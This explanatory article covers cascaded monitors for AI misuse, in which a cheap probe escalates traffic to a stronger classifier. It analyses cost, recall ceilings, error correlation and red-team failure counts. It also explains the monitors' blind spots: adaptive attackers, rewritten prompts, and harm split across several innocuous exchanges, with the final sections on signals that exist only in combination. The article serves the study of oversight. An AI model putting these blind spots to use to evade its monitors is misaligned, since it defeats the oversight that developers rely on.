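# Cascaded filtering in AI monitoring: what cheap first-stage filters miss when signals matter only in combination

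## How a monitoring cascade works and what its first stage limits

Cascaded filtering makes it practical to check a very large stream of items. A fast filter checks every item and discards most of them, and a slower, more accurate check examines the rest. Computer-vision researchers built a well-known face detector this way in 2001. AI developers now use the same design to search their language models' traffic for rare cases of misuse, such as a person seeking help with a biological weapon.

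A monitor is a system that reads an AI model's inputs, outputs or internal states and flags harm. It is separate from the model's training, which developers also use to teach the model to refuse harmful requests. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) judge current training techniques too fragile to rely on alone, and Google DeepMind, where they work, uses monitoring alongside training.

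The strongest monitors are expensive to run because they are themselves language models. Kramár and colleagues note that if the monitor is as capable as the model it watches, checking every interaction could double the cost of the service. *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, 2025) estimates that using Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku to screen traffic for the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet still adds about 25% to the cost. In its September 2026 safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reported adding a monitor for misaligned behaviour to all of the model's external tool-using work, "with significant compute cost".

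The usual way to reduce the cost of monitoring is to use a cascade, in which a cheap stage selects the items that a more expensive stage will check.

### A million exchanges a day

Take an operator whose model handles a million exchanges a day, an exchange being a user's input together with the model's response to it. Suppose that 100 of them are truly harmful. That share, 0.01%, is the prevalence. (The numbers are invented and round.)

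A first-stage filter reads all million exchanges and scores each one. The operator sets a score threshold, and the filter escalates every exchange above it to the second stage and drops the rest. Nobody normally examines the dropped exchanges again.

Suppose the threshold sends 50,000 of the day's 1,000,000 exchanges to the next stage, an escalation rate of 5%. These include 90 of the 100 harmful exchanges, so the filter's recall, the share of harmful exchanges it catches, is 90%. The other 49,910 are among the day's 999,900 harmless exchanges, so the false positive rate is just under 5%.

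The second stage is a stronger classifier with its own threshold. Suppose it flags 81 of the 90 harmful exchanges that reach it and 499 (1%) of the harmless ones.

| | Harmful | Harmless | Harmful share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All traffic | 100 | 999,900 | 0.01% |
| Escalated by the first stage | 90 | 49,910 | 0.18% |
| Flagged by the second stage | 81 | 499 | 14% |
| Dropped by the first stage | 10 | 949,990 | 0.001% |

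The whole system has a recall of 81% and a false positive rate of 0.05%. Most of what it flags is still harmless, which is hard to avoid at a prevalence of one in ten thousand, but 580 flags a day is manageable for an operator.

### What the operator saves

Every exchange incurs the cost of the first stage, and only escalated exchanges incur the cost of the second:

total cost per exchange = cost of stage one + (escalation rate × cost of stage two)

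Suppose a cascade monitors 1 million items a day and its first stage passes 5% of them to a stronger classifier. If a first-stage check uses 1 unit of compute and a second-stage check uses 3, running the stronger classifier on everything would use 3 million units a day. The cascade uses 1 million plus 5% of 3 million, or 1.15 million, which is about 38% as much.

In their version of the formula, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues multiply by the share of *harmless* examples that pass the first stage, because they assume harmful inputs are a negligible part of real traffic. The choice hardly matters in the example, where the two versions give 4.99% and 5%.

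*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a later Anthropic paper, describes a real system with the same cost ratio. Its first-stage classifier was about a third as large and as costly as the second-stage one, and it escalated roughly 10% of traffic. If the first stage costs 1 unit per exchange, the whole system costs an average of 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.3 units. The first stage accounts for 1/1.3, or 77%, of that total, despite being the cheaper classifier, because it reads every exchange.

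Only part of their reported saving comes from the cascade. The new system cost 5.4 times less than their earlier single classifier, but an updated and better optimised second-stage model gave a threefold reduction by itself. The cascade therefore accounts for a factor of about 1.8, somewhat less than the 2.3 that the formula gives with the round figures.

The first stage accounts for 77% of the bill, so the obvious next step is to make it cheaper. A probe is a small classifier that reads internal activations the monitored model has already computed, so running it adds almost no computation. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues estimate that a probe on a mid-sized open model takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate 4-billion-parameter classifier.

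The cheaper the first stage, the more the escalation rate affects the total cost. In the system whose first stage costs a third of the second, cutting the escalation rate from 10% to 5% lowers the total by about 12%. With a nearly free probe, the same cut halves it, which gives an operator who wants to save money a much stronger reason to escalate less traffic. But for the 1.3 units that the 10% cascade costs, an operator with a free probe could instead send 43% of all traffic to the strong classifier. Whether cheap filters make monitoring miss more or catch more therefore depends on whether the operator uses them to reduce spending or to escalate more traffic.

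### The recall ceiling

A harmful exchange ends up flagged only if the first stage escalates it and the second stage then flags it. So

recall of the system = recall of stage one × recall of stage two on the harmful cases that stage one passed

In the example, this is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. The last factor can't exceed 1, so the system's recall can't exceed the recall of stage one. With a panel of infallible experts in place of the strong classifier, the cascade would catch 90 harmful exchanges a day instead of 81, and the other ten would never reach the panel.

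The derivation assumes that everything the filter drops counts as harmless. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues use this rule in their comparisons and note that, with a high first-stage threshold, the cascade can perform worse than its first stage alone. This is probably because the filter may flag cases at a lower threshold when used alone, while the cascade's high threshold discards some of those cases before they reach a later stage.

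Some designs add a second, higher threshold, above which the first stage flags an item without sending it to a later stage. This does not raise the maximum share of harmful items the cascade can catch, because items below the lower threshold still get no further review.

The clearest example of how much a first stage can limit what a cascade detects in practice comes from a system unrelated to AI misuse. In *WebOverlay*, Huang, Yu and colleagues (2026) wanted to find web pages partly covered by a cookie banner or pop-up. They had an accurate image model and tried putting an object detector that needed less compute in front of it. They varied the detector's threshold on 2,364 pages, 420 of which had an overlay, and counted how many pages it passed on.

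| Pages sent to the accurate model | Overlays that survive the first stage |
|---|---|
| 98.9% | 100.0% |
| 88.6% | 95.0% |
| 62.6% | 79.0% |
| 46.7% | 69.0% |
| 36.4% | 60.2% |

When the detector forwards 46.7% of pages, it keeps 69% of the overlays. Forwarding the same number of pages at random would keep 46.7% of them on average, so the detector improves on chance by about 22 percentage points. The accurate model finds 86.9% of overlays when it reads every page, so at this setting the filter limits detection more than the model does.

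This was a poor filter, and Huang and colleagues present the experiment as a negative result. They conclude that a cascade is worthwhile only when the first stage uses almost no compute and also ranks items well. The 69% figure isn't a reliable estimate for a modern probe on language-model traffic, but it is still true in general that a strong second stage can't make up for a first stage that ranks badly.

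### The face detector of 2001

The cascades in AI monitoring descend from a face detector, and Kramár and colleagues trace their design back to it. Viola and Jones (2001), in *Rapid Object Detection using a Boosted Cascade of Simple Features*, wanted to find faces in images fast enough for video. Their detector slides a small window over the picture at many positions and sizes and checks each time whether the window contains a face. Almost no windows do, and one of their test sets had 507 faces in 75 million windows.

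Examining every window in detail would have taken too much computation. The first stage therefore checks only two simple patterns of light and dark (for example, the eye region tends to be darker than the cheeks), which takes about 60 processor instructions. Windows that pass go to a slightly more complex classifier, then to another, and a rejection at any stage is final.

The companion technical report has the arithmetic that made the design famous. In it, Viola and Jones (2001), in *Robust Real-time Object Detection*, consider ten stages, each of which keeps 99% of the faces that reach it and 30% of the non-faces:

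- faces kept: 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.90
- non-faces kept: 0.30¹⁰ ≈ 0.000006

Ten mediocre filters in a row pass only about six non-faces in a million, but they also reject one face in ten. Each stage rejects no more than one in a hundred of the faces that reach it, but the losses accumulate because a face rejected at any stage is not checked again.

Running all the stages on a window takes more than 80,000 operations, but the average window on that test set needed only 270 instructions. In a side experiment in the same report, a ten-stage cascade with 20 features per stage was about as accurate as a single 200-feature classifier and nearly ten times as fast. *Robust Real-Time Face Detection* (Viola and Jones, 2004) adds that a cascade can search hundreds of millions of non-faces for hard training examples, far more than a single large classifier could be trained on.

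### Why the rates must be conditional

Multiplying the stage rates is valid only because Viola and Jones define each stage's rate "on the examples that get through to it", not on ordinary images. If a stage keeps 30% of non-faces when tested alone, ten identical copies of it in a row still keep 30%, because every non-face that passes the first copy also passes the other nine.

Real stages fall somewhere between identical and independent. In the face detector, each stage trains on the mistakes of the stages before it. This makes its task harder, so deeper stages have higher false positive rates at the same detection rate.

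The operator with a million exchanges can easily make this mistake. Suppose the engineers test each stage separately on all 100 harmful exchanges, and each stage catches 90. The cascade catches 90 if both stages miss the same ten exchanges, and 80 if their misses don't overlap. Multiplying the two catch rates gives an estimate of 81, so the possible error in recall is modest, at most nine exchanges out of 100.

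The cascade's false alarm rate depends on how much the two stages' errors overlap. Suppose there are a million harmless exchanges a day, the filter passes 5% of them to the strong classifier, and the strong classifier would flag 1% of them if it read everything. If the two stages' errors are independent, the cascade flags 0.05% of harmless traffic, or about 500 exchanges a day. If the filter passes on every harmless exchange that the strong classifier would flag, the cascade flags the full 1%, or about 10,000 a day.

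*Agentic Security* (2026), a survey of language-model tools for security testing, gives an example of how a second stage raises precision, the share of flagged items that are truly positive. In the example, 5% of all items are positive. The first stage has a recall of 0.9 and a false positive rate of 0.3, and the second has 0.85 and 0.1. Each stage multiplies the odds that a flagged item is positive by its recall divided by its false positive rate, so the odds rise from 1:19 to 3:19 after the first stage and 25.5:19 after the second. Precision is 0.14 after the first stage and 0.57 after the second. If the second stage repeats the first stage's errors, its multiplier falls to 1 and it adds no precision. The survey warns that two prompts to the same underlying model come close to this case.

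Recall in the independent version drops from 0.9 to about 0.77. A second stage can remove false alarms, but it can't recover true cases that the first stage missed.

### Cheap false alarms, final misses

The two kinds of error at the first stage have very different consequences. If the filter in the example worked alone, it would refuse 49,910 harmless exchanges a day, which no operator would accept. In a cascade, each of those errors leads to one extra check, and the users involved mostly notice nothing. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues make this the central argument for their design. Because flagged exchanges are escalated "rather than refused" outright, the first stage can raise many more alarms, and a weaker model is good enough for it. In their later system, a probe escalates about 5.5% of production traffic while the whole cascade refuses 0.05%, or roughly one refusal for every 110 escalations.

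A first stage can even flag content that is usually innocent. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues describe a two-tier system at OpenAI whose first tier only determines whether content relates to biology. That is a reasonable basis for a closer look, though it would be an absurd one for refusal.

The second stage never sees the harmful exchanges that the filter misses, so it cannot correct those errors. It does read every false alarm, so the operator can count them and measure the computing they waste. The ten missed exchanges look just like the 949,990 harmless ones dropped with them, and no log entry records the error. An operator who tunes the filter using only the visible errors will want to raise the threshold to reduce wasted computing.

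Viola and Jones call the false negative rate, the share of faces lost, the "key measure" of the first filter in their face detector. They lowered the filter's threshold until it kept every face in their validation set, even though it then also let through 40% of the non-faces. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues similarly set the first-stage threshold in their two-stage system low enough to flag the vast majority of examples from Anthropic's internal adversarial testing.

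This is a sensible way to set a threshold, but the threshold's expected performance holds only for cases like those in the tuning set. A kind of harm missing from that set could receive any score, high or low.

### Harm that no single exchange contains

The unit of analysis for every quantity so far is the exchange, which the monitor scores as one case. To compute recall, the operator labels each exchange in a set as harmful or harmless, then checks which of the harmful ones the filter passed to the next stage. The 90% ceiling therefore limits the share of harmful exchanges that the monitor can find.

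Suppose instead that one user has five exchanges over a week that are harmful in combination, but each looks like ordinary traffic. The filter escalates each one with a probability of about 5%, the same as for any ordinary exchange. If the five scores are independent, the probability that all five reach the second stage is 0.05⁵, or about three in ten million. Even if all five did, the strong classifier would evaluate them one at a time.

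First-stage recall stays at 90%, because each of the five exchanges is labeled "harmless" on its own and the filter was right to drop them by that standard. The operator has still missed a harmful case, which the recall figure doesn't count. How often this happens depends on whether the parts of such a case leave some faint trace that a cheap filter can detect when it reads them alone. If they don't, it depends on what else the filter can read alongside them.

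## What tested cascades miss when the harm shows in one exchange

A cheap first stage can work very well when a single exchange reveals the harm. In published tests on language-model inputs, cascades have matched a strong classifier at a tenth or a fiftieth of its cost, and some have done slightly better than the strong classifier alone. The cost savings are well supported, but the evidence that cascades miss no more than a single strong classifier is weaker, because some tests counted very few failures and others used much cleaner data than real traffic.

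### The case for a cheap first stage

Cunningham, Peng and colleagues tested cascades on requests for help with biological weapons. Their second stage was a classifier as large as the model it protected. For the first stage they tried smaller language models, several kinds of probe, and a version of the large model with only its last layer retrained, so that it reused the computation of all the earlier layers. They trained on about 70,000 synthetic prompts and tested on about 6,500 harmful prompts, 2,500 of them from people who had tried to get dangerous answers out of Anthropic's models.

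The best probe and the retrained layer each cut the cost of monitoring more than tenfold without a significant loss of performance. Anthropic keeps its models' architecture confidential, so the study uses illustrative costs: 0.1% of the large classifier's cost for the probe and 4.25% for the retrained layer. To save tenfold, the whole cascade can cost at most 10% as much as running the large classifier on everything, so it can escalate 9.9% of harmless prompts with the probe and 5.75% with the retrained layer. If both first stages cost twice as much, those shares would fall to 9.8% and 1.5%. The result for the probe is therefore much less sensitive to the assumed costs.

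McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, aimed more broadly to detect any interaction that could have serious real-world consequences, including sincere requests for medical or investment advice. Their probes read one layer of Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, and used as little as a millionth of the computation that the language-model monitors in the comparison needed.

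At a false positive rate of 1%, McKenzie and colleagues' best probe caught 43% of the high-stakes cases and the best language-model monitor caught 55%. Neither is good enough to block users on its own. The researchers point out that the probe's recall is much better at false positive rates of 20–40%, which a first-stage filter can tolerate. But those rates are high even for a filter, since an operator who escalates 20% of harmless traffic runs the strong monitor about four times as often as one who escalates 5%.

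They then built cascades in which a language model checked only the cases where the probe was least certain, and averaged the two scores. With a fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter model as the second stage, checking 40% of cases worked as well as running that model on all of them. For most monitors, combining the probe and the language model worked better than using either one alone, even when the language model was weaker than the probe. The exception was the strongest monitor, a prompted Llama-3.3-70B, where the cascade came close to the monitor's own performance with much less computation but did not exceed it.

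These cascade results are in AUROC, the probability that a monitor scores a random high-stakes case above a random low-stakes one. An operator cares more about recall at a low false positive rate, and a higher AUROC doesn't guarantee higher recall at that rate.

The Gemini probes look for prompts that seek help with cyberattacks. Kramár and colleagues compared their selected probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted to classify the same inputs. The probe's weighted error was 2.64%, and Flash's was 2.04%. A cascade that sent about 8% of inputs to Flash and let the probe decide the rest had a lower error than Flash alone, at roughly a fiftieth of the cost. The error bars are wide and mostly overlap, so the result is stronger evidence that the cascade is about as accurate as Flash than that it is more accurate.

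Sending 8% of inputs to Flash should cost about a twelfth as much as sending all of them, but the reported cost is a fiftieth. This implies that the inputs Flash read were only a quarter as expensive as the average input. The test data include coding inputs that average more than 900,000 tokens, and the cascade probably left most of these to the probe. The saving may be closer to twelvefold on traffic with fewer very long inputs.

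*Constitutional Classifiers++* has the best evidence from live use. From 1 December 2025, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues ran their final system for a month in a shadow deployment, alongside the live system, on real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic. Its probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic to a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, and the final score for each escalated exchange combined both stages. The system used about a fortieth as much computation as their earlier single classifier.

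Most of that saving comes from the probe. If the probe uses almost no compute, escalating 5.5% of traffic takes one-eighteenth of the compute needed to run the second stage on everything. The newer second-stage model cuts compute by a further factor of about three, as it did in the two-stage system without probes. Together these factors imply a 54-fold saving. The actual saving is 40-fold, possibly because escalated exchanges are longer than average.

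Before that deployment, the same researchers had compared probes and classifiers on about 7,000 adversarial exchanges from testers whose work they had kept out of the training data. The probe did better than the small first-stage classifier from the earlier cascade, and almost as well as the second-stage classifier, which was three times as large. A cascade of the probe and the larger classifier was more robust than the larger classifier alone and used a hundredth of the compute. The probe also flagged more harmless scientific requests, which is tolerable in a first stage.

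### How a cascade can beat its own second stage

A weak filter can improve a strong classifier by removing some of its false alarms. At a fixed threshold, the strong classifier's recall can't rise, because the filter can only take exchanges away from it. But with fewer false alarms, the operator has room to lower that threshold, which can raise recall.

This example returns to the operator with 100 harmful and 999,900 harmless exchanges a day, using new invented figures for the two stages. Run alone, the strong classifier flags 0.1% of harmless exchanges at its strict setting and 1% at its loose setting. The filter passes 98% of harmful exchanges and 5% of harmless ones on to the classifier, and the two stages make errors independently.

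| | Harmful exchanges caught | False alarms a day |
|---|---|---|
| Strong classifier alone, strict | 80 | 1,000 |
| Strong classifier alone, loose | 92 | 10,000 |
| Filter, then strong classifier on its loose setting | 90 | 500 |

The cascade catches ten more harmful exchanges than the strict setting and raises half as many false alarms. Compared with the loose setting, it misses two more harmful exchanges but raises 9,500 fewer false alarms. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues found that their cascade often slightly outperformed the large classifier, even though they did not average the scores. They think the two stages made uncorrelated errors, so a low first-stage threshold removed many more would-be false positives than would-be true positives.

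Each stage in the *Agentic Security* example raised the odds by a factor called its likelihood ratio, which is its recall divided by its false positive rate. This ratio is 0.98/0.05 = 19.6 for the filter and 0.92/0.01 = 92 for the loose classifier. The likelihood ratios of independent stages multiply, so a flag from the cascade has a likelihood ratio of about 1,800.

Real stages are seldom independent. Medical researchers have the same problem when they confirm one test with another, and *Estimation of the sensitivity and specificity of two serum ELISAs*, a study of tests for an intestinal infection in sheep, gives formulas that allow for it. Translated into monitoring terms, they are:

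recall of the cascade = recall₁ × recall₂ + covariance on harmful cases

false positive rate of the cascade = FPR₁ × FPR₂ + covariance on harmless cases

The covariance is how much more often both stages flag the same case than they would by chance. It is zero when the errors are independent.

In the example, the product of the two false positive rates is 0.05%, so even a small covariance can exceed it. The next table keeps recall at 90% and varies the share of the strong classifier's false alarms that the filter also passes.

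| Share of the classifier's false alarms that the filter passes | Correlation on harmless traffic | False alarms a day | Likelihood ratio of the cascade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% (independent) | 0 | 500 | 1,800 |
| 20% | 0.07 | 2,000 | 450 |
| 50% | 0.21 | 5,000 | 180 |
| 100% | 0.44 | 10,000 | 90 |

The last row, where the filter removes no false alarms, is the extreme case from the earlier example. In the second row, a correlation of only 0.07 quadruples the false alarms. The cascade raises fewer false alarms than the strong classifier on its strict setting only if the filter passes less than 10% of the loose classifier's false alarms, which corresponds to a correlation below about 0.02.

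Shared errors affect recall much less, and they help it. The cascade catches 92 harmful exchanges if the strong classifier would also miss the two that the filter misses, and 90 if it would catch them. So a filter that makes the same mistakes as the second stage can still save money, even though it can't improve accuracy.

Positive dependence between the two stages makes the second look better than it is. *Two-test algorithms for infectious disease diagnosis*, a modelling study about COVID-19, explains that with such dependence the second test's sensitivity is higher among people who tested positive the first time and lower among those who tested negative. An operator who measures the strong classifier only on escalated exchanges will therefore overestimate how many harmful cases it would find in the dropped traffic.

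*A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* considers positive correlation more plausible than independence and recommends trying low, moderate and high values when nobody has measured it. AI developers have less reason to guess, since they can run both stages on the same labelled cases and count the overlap.

### Do the stages make different mistakes?

Published results suggest that probes and language models make different mistakes. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues ranked adversarial exchanges by each classifier's score. The probe's ranking agreed less with the larger external classifier's than the two external classifiers' rankings agreed with each other. Combining the probe with the larger external classifier also helped more than combining the two external classifiers. The probe reads the protected model's activations, while the external classifiers are separate language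 models that read the text, which may be why their errors overlap less with the probe's.

That result concerns harmful exchanges, but the improvement in the worked example depends on the errors for harmless ones. A low correlation between the two scores on attacks is a good reason to average them, though it is weaker evidence that the filter will remove the second stage's false alarms.

The Gemini results also allow a rough check. The table gives the share of attacks that each monitor missed when it worked alone.

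| Type of input | Missed by Gemini 2.5 Flash | Missed by the selected probe |
|---|---|---|
| Short attack prompts | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Attack prompts within very long inputs | 6.1% | 3.0% |
| Attacks using known jailbreaks | 8.7% | 2.4% |
| Conversations that become malicious | 13.5% | 26.3% |
| Attack prompts that a model rewrote to avoid detection | 20.7% | 42.5% |

(A jailbreak is a technique for getting a model to answer requests it should refuse.)

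The probe must have caught at least 72% of the known-jailbreak inputs that Flash missed, and Flash must have caught at least 51% of the rewritten prompts that the probe missed. The two monitors therefore miss partly different inputs, so combining them could catch more than either does alone. The probe also raised more false alarms on ordinary short inputs, at 0.7% compared with 0.3% for Flash.

The last two rows are worrying for a cascade because the first stage does much worse than the second. Flash can recover the probe's misses only when the probe's score is uncertain enough for the conversation to be passed on. A malicious conversation that the probe confidently scores as harmless never reaches Flash.

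McKenzie and colleagues' probe gave a high-stakes score to a harmless message from someone who had gone out through an emergency exit to collect a food delivery and wondered whether this was very wrong. When they removed the word "emergency", the score fell. A second-stage language model that understands the sentence would probably correct this false alarm.

How much the two stages' errors overlap also depends on what the first stage is designed to detect. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues contrast their first stage, which detects attempts at misuse, with the topic filter in OpenAI's two-tier system, which sends content about biology to a more compute-intensive monitor. A topic filter should have high recall, since it only has to recognise the subject. But the second monitor's false alarms will mostly be harmless questions about biology, and the filter sends those on by design. It therefore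 saves a lot of computation but probably removes few of those false alarms, which puts it near the bottom row of the table of correlations.

Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Probes*, built a cascade whose stages have even more in common. It starts with a linear probe, which adds up weighted activations. If the result is uncertain, it adds terms that multiply activations together, first in pairs and then in larger groups. Every stage reads the same activations and adjusts the previous stage's score. Oldfield and colleagues report that this cascade performs about as well as the full classifier and uses only slightly more parameters on average than the linear probe. Matching the full classifier is about as much as one would expect from stages with so much in common.

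### A benchmark where most cascades gain nothing

The strongest published evidence against expecting an accuracy gain comes from research outside AI monitoring. Rafe and Das (2026), in *Benchmarking System One decision models against trained classifiers and language models*, tested small models that choose from a fixed list of options and give each option a probability. The tasks included deciding how to handle an invoice and sorting customer requests into 150 categories. When the small model's confidence fell below a threshold, a stronger model answered instead.

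Rafe and Das compared 28 such cascades with the better of their two stages. Only six were more accurate, and the 95% interval for each gain included zero. They also tested cascades with other second stages, and two of these showed clear gains. One cost more than twice as much as its second stage alone, and the other combined two weak models and was still far less accurate than the best single model.

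Their analysis shows where a gain has to come from:

accuracy of the cascade = accuracy of stage one + (escalated share × stage two's advantage on the escalated cases)

The cascade beats stage one alone only if stage two does better on the cases passed to it. For the cascade to beat stage two alone, stage one must do better than stage two on the cases it doesn't pass on, which is much harder when stage two is the stronger model.

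The best result in the main comparison shows how small the second effect can be. A small model with 86.3% accuracy escalated a quarter of customer requests to a stronger model with 91.3% accuracy, and the cascade reached 92.7%. By the formula, the stronger model was about 26 percentage points more accurate on the escalated requests, and the small model was about 1.8 points more accurate on the rest. The cascade gave eight more correct answers out of 600 than the stronger model alone, with an interval for the gain of −0.7 to 2.8 points, while the cost fell by 57%.

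In monitoring, a first-stage filter labels every exchange it doesn't pass on as harmless. On those exchanges, it is more accurate than the strong classifier if the strong classifier would have raised more false alarms than it found harmful exchanges. This condition is easy to meet at a prevalence of 0.01%, where there are 9,999 harmless exchanges for every harmful one. Sorting customer requests doesn't give a filter this advantage, so the benchmark probably understates how well a filter can work for rare misuse. But accuracy counts a missed weapons request as no worse than a false alarm, so the condition is more lenient than an operator should want.

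Rafe and Das chose every threshold on data separate from the cases they scored. They warn that picking the threshold that works best on the scored cases overstates how well a cascade will perform when deployed. Kramár and colleagues were less strict, setting their routing policies on validation data but using test results to pick the best point on the cost curve. They argue that this is harmless because they varied only one parameter. The bias is probably small, but their accuracy gain over Flash is also small, so their cost saving is the more reliable result.

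### Two serious failures against five

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues ran the most demanding test of whether a cascade misses more than a single classifier does. They offered testers up to $35,000 to break successive versions of their system. The testers tried to get answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. An attack counted as a serious failure if it got answers to more than five of the questions, each with at least half the detail that an unprotected model would give.

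The single classifier had 2 serious failures in 226,000 attempts and the two-stage cascade had 5 in 569,000, or 0.00885 and 0.00878 per thousand. The researchers conclude from these nearly identical rates that the cascade is as robust as the single classifier, but with so few failures, the true rates could be very different.

A Poisson interval gives the range of underlying rates compatible with a count, assuming failures occur independently and at a constant rate. The 95% intervals below are calculated from the published counts.

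| System | Serious failures | Attempts | Failures per 1,000 attempts | 95% interval | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.019 | 0.010–0.032 | 100 |
| Single classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.009 | 0.001–0.032 | 150 |
| Two-stage cascade | 5 | 569,000 | 0.009 | 0.003–0.021 | 28 |
| Production cascade with probe | 1 | 198,000 | 0.005 | 0.0001–0.028 | 3.5 |

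Given these counts, the two-stage cascade's failure rate could be anywhere from one-sixth to ten times the single classifier's. The test rules out a catastrophic loss of robustness but not a doubling of the failure rate. Detecting a doubling reliably would take about 70 serious failures, or roughly 2.6 million attempts on each system.

The production cascade has the lowest observed failure rate, but that may be due to chance. If its underlying rate were the same as the oldest system's, a result at least this favourable would occur about 15% of the time.

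The intervals also understate the uncertainty because they assume that attempts are independent. One skilled tester can account for several failures, and attempts vary widely in quality.

The rules also changed between the tests. For both cascades, the researchers replaced four of the eight questions, gave testers the old questions and marking criteria to practise on, and made access easier, which should have helped the testers. But the researchers also reduced the rewards for attacks that answered fewer questions, which may have discouraged some attacks that count as serious failures without answering all eight. It is hard to say which effect was larger.

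Other results are less favourable to the two-stage cascade than its failure rate. Testers took 33 hours on average to find a serious failure in it, less time than with the single classifier. Expert testers outside the reward programme also found attacks on the cascade that worked across the target questions, although they needed considerable effort and automated tools.

The failure counts for each system don't separate attacks that the first stage dropped from attacks that the second stage read and cleared, so they give no estimate of first-stage recall. To fix the failures, an operator would need to know which stage missed each attack.

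### Test data that are cleaner than traffic

McKenzie and colleagues balanced their test sets so that half the cases were high-stakes. On such a set, about 98% of the flags from a probe with 43% recall and a 1% false positive rate are correct. If only one case in ten thousand were high-stakes, the same probe would flag 43 true cases and about 10,000 false ones each day for the operator with a million daily exchanges. Fewer than one flag in 200 would then be correct.

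The balance of harmful and harmless exchanges in the test set also affects the cascade, which sent the language model the cases with probe scores closest to the median. In a balanced set, the median lies roughly between the two groups, where the probe is least certain. In real traffic, where harm is rare, the median exchange is ordinary, so the same rule would send ordinary exchanges to the language model and leave the most suspicious ones to the probe. An operator could still escalate uncertain cases but would have to define uncertainty differently, and the measured gain may not carry over.

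They also removed the difficult cases. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, rated the stakes of each case from 1 to 10, and they discarded cases rated 4 to 7 or labelled with low confidence. This was a reasonable way to get reliable labels, and their manual checks largely agreed with the labels. But real traffic contains many cases rated 4 to 7, and both stages probably make more errors on these. The two stages may also make more of the same errors, which would further reduce the benefit of the cascade.

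Anthropic's 2025 data differ from real traffic in two ways that skew the results in opposite directions. The harmless test prompts included many that look dangerous, so the false positive rates are probably higher than they would be in normal use. The harmful prompts from human testers make the cascade look better, because the researchers included a prompt only if an existing output classifier had judged the model's response harmful. This excludes any attack that fooled that classifier, so the test provides little evidence about whether the cascade would catch such attacks.

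The Gemini study has representative ordinary traffic and a wider range of attacks, but its error measure weights the false positive rate on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as the false negative rate on attacks. This suits a company that doesn't want to block ordinary users, but it also lets a cascade improve its score by reducing false alarms slightly while missing more attacks. The paper's introduction describes the cascade as having a lower false negative rate than the language model alone, but the graph it cites plots the weighted error, which doesn't show whether the cascade misses fewer attacks.

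### People who adapt to the filter

A fixed test set measures a filter against attacks that people devised for another system. In the 2025 study, the testers had attacked Claude 3.5 models without knowing about the probes or having access to them. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues warn that their results may not hold against people who adapt to the first stage. Even a small loss of quality in that stage could matter a great deal if it is easier to fool.

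This is a serious objection to the 2025 result, and it also changes how to interpret the correlation between stages. The filter misses a stable percentage of harmful exchanges when the attacks are fixed, but someone who keeps trying needs to find only one approach that the filter reliably misses. Average recall is a poor measure of how hard that is.

The production test in *Constitutional Classifiers++* partly answers this question. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking the real cascade, including its probe, and found one serious failure. It took 30 hours to find, longer than the first serious failure in any of the other three systems. No tester found an attack that got sufficiently detailed answers to all eight questions. A probe evidently doesn't give every attacker an easy way in, but one failure is too few to show that the cascade is safer than a single classifier.

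Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind say that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks. Their table of missed attacks shows that Flash, too, has trouble with rewritten prompts, so removing the first stage would not solve the problem. McKenzie and colleagues note that linear probes are known to be vulnerable to targeted attacks, though these often require access to the model's internals, which users of a commercial service don't normally have.

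### One label for each case

In all these monitoring tests, each case has its own label and the monitor scores it separately. Anthropic's training data have one label per exchange, and McKenzie and colleagues use one per interaction. The Gemini data include conversations that become malicious over several turns, but each conversation is a single input with a single label. In the tests with paid attackers, an attack counts as a serious failure only if it gets answers to at least six questions, but the classifier judges each exchange separately.

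A harmful case made of several inputs, each correctly labelled harmless, does not appear in any of these test sets.

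## Three ways a signal can exist only in combination

A weak filter can miss an item that is harmful on its own. The Gemini probe missed many rewritten attack prompts this way, and a better classifier could have caught them.

To separate this problem from a deeper one, imagine an ideal reader that looks at one item at a time. It knows exactly how often each sort of item occurs in harmful and in harmless cases, and it reports the true probability of harm given that item. If the ideal reader reports a high probability and the real filter a low one, the signal is merely hard to read. If the ideal reader reports a low probability for every item in a case, but would report a high one after reading the items together, the signal exists only in combination. This can happen in three ways:

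- **Pure interaction.** No item, read alone, moves the probability of harm away from the base rate. The items together do.
- **Conjunction.** A few items each raise the probability, perhaps a great deal, but none of them lifts it over the filter's threshold. Together they do.
- **Accumulation.** Many items each shift the probability slightly, and only their total is strong evidence.

Whether a filter misses a conjunction or an accumulation depends on its threshold, so lowering the threshold may let some of these cases through to the second stage. But a filter that scores items one at a time cannot detect a pure interaction at any threshold.

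### Pure interaction: two coin flips

Suppose a case consists of two items. Each item independently has a 50% chance of having a certain feature, and the case is harmful when exactly one item has it (an exclusive-or rule).

| First item | Second item | Probability | Harmful? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature absent | Feature absent | 25% | No |
| Feature absent | Feature present | 25% | Yes |
| Feature present | Feature absent | 25% | Yes |
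| Feature present | Feature present | 25% | No |

Half of all cases are harmful. A reader who finds the feature in the first item can rule out the top two rows, but one of the two remaining rows is harmful, so the probability of harm is still 50%. It is also 50% if the first item lacks the feature, or if the reader has only the second item. A reader with both items knows for certain whether the case is harmful.

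Information theory measures this in bits, where one bit is the information in the result of a fair coin flip. Each item alone carries 0 bits about harm, and the pair carries 1. *Quantifying synergistic mutual information* (2012) calls exclusive-or the canonical example of synergy, information that a set carries as a whole but no single member carries alone.

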